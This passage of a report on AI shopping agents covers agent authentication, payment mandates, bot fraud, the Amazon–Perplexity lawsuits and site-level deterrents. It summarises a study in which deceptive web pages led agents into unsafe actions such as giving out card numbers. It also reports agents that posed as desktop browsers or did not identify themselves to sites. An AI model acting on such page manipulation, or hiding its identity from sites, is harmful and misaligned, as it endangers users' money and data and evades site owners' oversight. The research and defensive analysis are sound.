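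An agent can ignore the rules, and a reseller's agent presumably would. But an agent that uses a forbidden button gives the shop a reason to block it, even if the shop can't tell who sent it. Marro and colleagues expect this to let sites concentrate on blocking the agents that break rules. They think the approach will suit shops and booking sites better than sites funded by advertising, which may not want agents at all.

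Few sites publish even simpler statements. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* describes a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding redirects and ad servers. In April 2026, 78% of the sites had a robots.txt file, but only 4% used it to state their preferences on AI use, according to Webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). Fewer than 15 sites had either of two newer file types that help agents find a site's direct interfaces.

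### Proving that the customer agreed to pay

Neither a signature nor a manifest shows that the runner agreed to buy the shoes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, is meant to prove this by having the customer sign a digital mandate. The mandate can cover a specific basket or set conditions in advance, such as one pair in size 42 for at most $150.

The card networks want shops to recognize approved agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. Visa-approved agents sign their requests, and shops check the signatures against keys that Visa provides. Mastercard's Agent Pay, also from 2025, gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the customer's card number. Akamai says Web Bot Auth can work alongside AP2, and promotes "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on banks' checks on their customers.

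These schemes should help more with stolen cards than with scalping, because a reseller can sign a mandate for his own card as easily as an ordinary buyer can. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* calls the gap between admitting agents and verifying them an organization's "biggest emerging vulnerability". That seems too strong while agents buy so little. Still, Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, list identity and authorization that work across services among the open problems. They also warn that an agent may trust another agent or service too readily and act beyond what its user intended.

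### A false name and a missing one

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that during one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Cequence, a security firm that sells protection against bots, identified the visitors as a credential-stuffing operation. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted that week across five industries.

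Cequence relied on the visitors' behavior as evidence, since a customer's agent has no reason to visit only the sign-in page and fail every time. It also had to rely on behavior in a case it described in June (Cequence, 2026), because the agents sent requests directly instead of through a browser whose traits could be examined.

The marketplace may have returned these errors for some reason other than wrong passwords. At the success rate of one in a thousand assumed earlier, about 414 attempts should have worked.

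If the genuine agent had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have refused any visitor that used its name without a valid signature. The attackers could then have dropped the name and posed as ordinary browsers. A genuine agent also presented itself as a desktop browser at a large telecom company, where it logged in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put devices in baskets. Its traffic appeared the day after a big consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000.

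The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt a new browser version, whereas this traffic went from almost none to about 98% on that version in 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator had updated all its browsers at once. This is strong evidence of automation, though the link to the newly launched agent rests mostly on timing. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the traffic's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the company let them continue under monitoring.

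Bot scores can also miss attacks. At one consumer brand, behavioral analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional detection.

### When a page misleads an honest agent

An agent with a checkable name and an honest user can still do harm if a web page deceives it. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source agent frameworks on ordinary tasks such as shopping, applying for jobs and filling in surveys. The pages used tricks that work on people, such as false urgency, promised rewards and forged identities, to get the agent to do something unsafe, such as entering a bank card number in a survey. They contained no hidden commands or malicious code.

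The tricks worked 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time when the page forged a trusted identity. All five frameworks ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current agents may do much better. Wu and colleagues also counted as successes some borderline cases that a careful person might also fall into, such as giving out the user's work email address while answering her mail.

They then built a module that checks, before each risky action, whether the page fits what the agent already knows and whether the action fits the user's goal. The module cut the attacks' success rate by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. After a cut of that size, about 15% of the attacks would still work.

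The runner's agent described earlier, which a malicious page misled into ordering ten pairs, could send the shop that order with a valid signature. A mandate limited to one pair would stop the order, but a vague one, such as permission to buy "running gear", might not.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user, alleging that the agent didn't identify itself. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and barred its agents from Amazon, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

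On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges held that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person". They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. They ruled only on what "access" means in that law, on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

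Amazon then relied on contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users now see a message that unauthorized agents violate the conditions they accepted as Amazon customers. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

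The appeals court noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, sees a problem whether or not courts enforce such terms. If sites can enforce them widely, people could face legal trouble for visiting a site whose rules they never looked up. If sites can't, courts would disregard an owner's clear statement that agents are unwelcome.

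The August ruling may also protect Muse less than Comet. The judges reasoned that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers, but nearly all of Muse's requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud servers. Goldman thinks the opinion encourages courts to examine what an agent's provider does for its users, and to hold the provider responsible once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

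### Limits that apply to every visitor

A site can impose caps, deposits and delays without knowing who is visiting. The invented payment-request job, in which an agent approaches 1,000 firms and 1% of them pay $200, is a hard test of these limits because small charges barely affected it. Suppose the swindler has to send the requests through an invoicing site that can set rules for its users. The figures for these rules are also invented, and the account prices come from the earlier fake-account example.

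| Rule on the invoicing site | What happens | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 firms pay | $1,800 |
| Ten requests per account, phone number required | The swindler needs 100 accounts at $0.71 | $1,729 |
| Ten requests per account, identity document required | The swindler needs 100 accounts at $20.71 | −$271 |
| $5 deposit per request to a new customer, lost if the customer reports fraud | 40% of the firms report it | −$200 |
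| Three-day hold on payments to a new payee | 70% of the firms that paid notice and cancel | $400 |
| The same hold, plus a call to a number the firm already had | Each check stops 70% of the remaining payments | −$20 |

A cap works only if accounts are expensive. With cheap ones, the swindler opens more and hardly notices.

A charge of $1.80 per attempt would drive honest people away. The deposit avoids this because an honest seller gets the $5 back, and sending 20 invoices to new customers ties up only $100 for a few weeks. The deposit makes the swindle unprofitable once more than 36% of the firms report it, so the site has to make reporting easy and watch for customers who make false reports.

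The hold alone isn't enough, but it gives people time for the phone call. Together, the two turn the profit into a small loss. They would also slow honest payments, so the site might apply them only the first time a firm pays someone.

At the shoe shop, a household cap can restrict resellers more than an account cap can. If the shop sells one pair per delivery address, a reseller with 40 accounts needs 40 addresses to use them all, and a model can't supply those. The cap would also prevent two runners who share a flat from each buying a pair.

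Refunds need a different check. In the earlier example, a customer with a convincing forged photograph succeeded 80% of the time and made $39 on average. If a review of the order history and courier records cut the success rate to 40%, the customer would lose $13 on average. The customer breaks even at a 50% success rate.

Requiring extra verification only for risky actions, as Cequence also advises, would not affect most agents. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account.

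### Refusals and bans by AI developers

A commercial AI developer can stop some abuse before it reaches any site, by training its models to refuse and by closing accounts. It can also notice patterns that a single victim can't. In the payment-request job, each firm sees one plausible invoice, while the developer may see one account researching a thousand firms.

But a banned user can get another account. Kasada (2026) reports that criminal marketplaces it monitors sold an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts a day in the first quarter of 2026, compared with six a day three months earlier. Some buyers may just want a cheap subscription, but the trade makes bans easier to get around. Models also tend not to refuse abusive requests that look like ordinary shopping or office work.

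Openly downloadable models have no such gate, and their users have no account to lose. Sophos (2026) judges that such models have become useful enough to take on engineering work. They may also be inexpensive for web tasks. DeepSeek publishes models for download, and one of them cost 12 cents a task in Browser Use's test. At that price the payment-request job would earn $1,880, slightly more than before. Developers' controls can therefore make abuse harder for casual abusers and expose careless ones, but a shop can't count on those controls to stop a determined swindler.

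### Privacy, gatekeepers and small shops

Signing helps sites recognize an agent but could also help them track its user. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a role, not a person, because a personal key would let sites follow someone around the web. At checkout, however, a shop most wants to know whether a particular customer agreed to the order. Using a company-wide signature for browsing and personal proof only at payment would expose less. Household caps also reduce privacy, since the shop has to store and compare addresses.

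Another objection is that a few large companies could end up deciding which agents may use the web. Under Web Bot Auth, anyone can publish a key without permission, and the IETF group is supposed to avoid creating new points of central control. But most sites will probably leave the checking to a network such as Cloudflare or Akamai, and a new agent from a small developer may not be on that network's list of trusted bots. Visa's scheme gives it similar power over shopping agents. Amazon checks signatures for its cloud customers while keeping rival agents out of its own store.

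The same worry about control came up in the Perplexity case. EFF, Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the ruling, said that barring Comet would "impair consumer choice".

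Small shops are the least able to take these measures. To check signatures itself, a shop has to fetch and store keys, and guard against visitors who give it a malicious address to fetch them from. If it leaves the checking to a network, it also accepts the network's judgment about which bots are genuine. A manifest is just a text file, but it affects only agents that choose to read it. Reviewing refunds takes staff time, though perhaps not much. Twenty claims a month at ten minutes each would cost the shoe shop about $67 at $20 an hour, roughly half the price of one pair.
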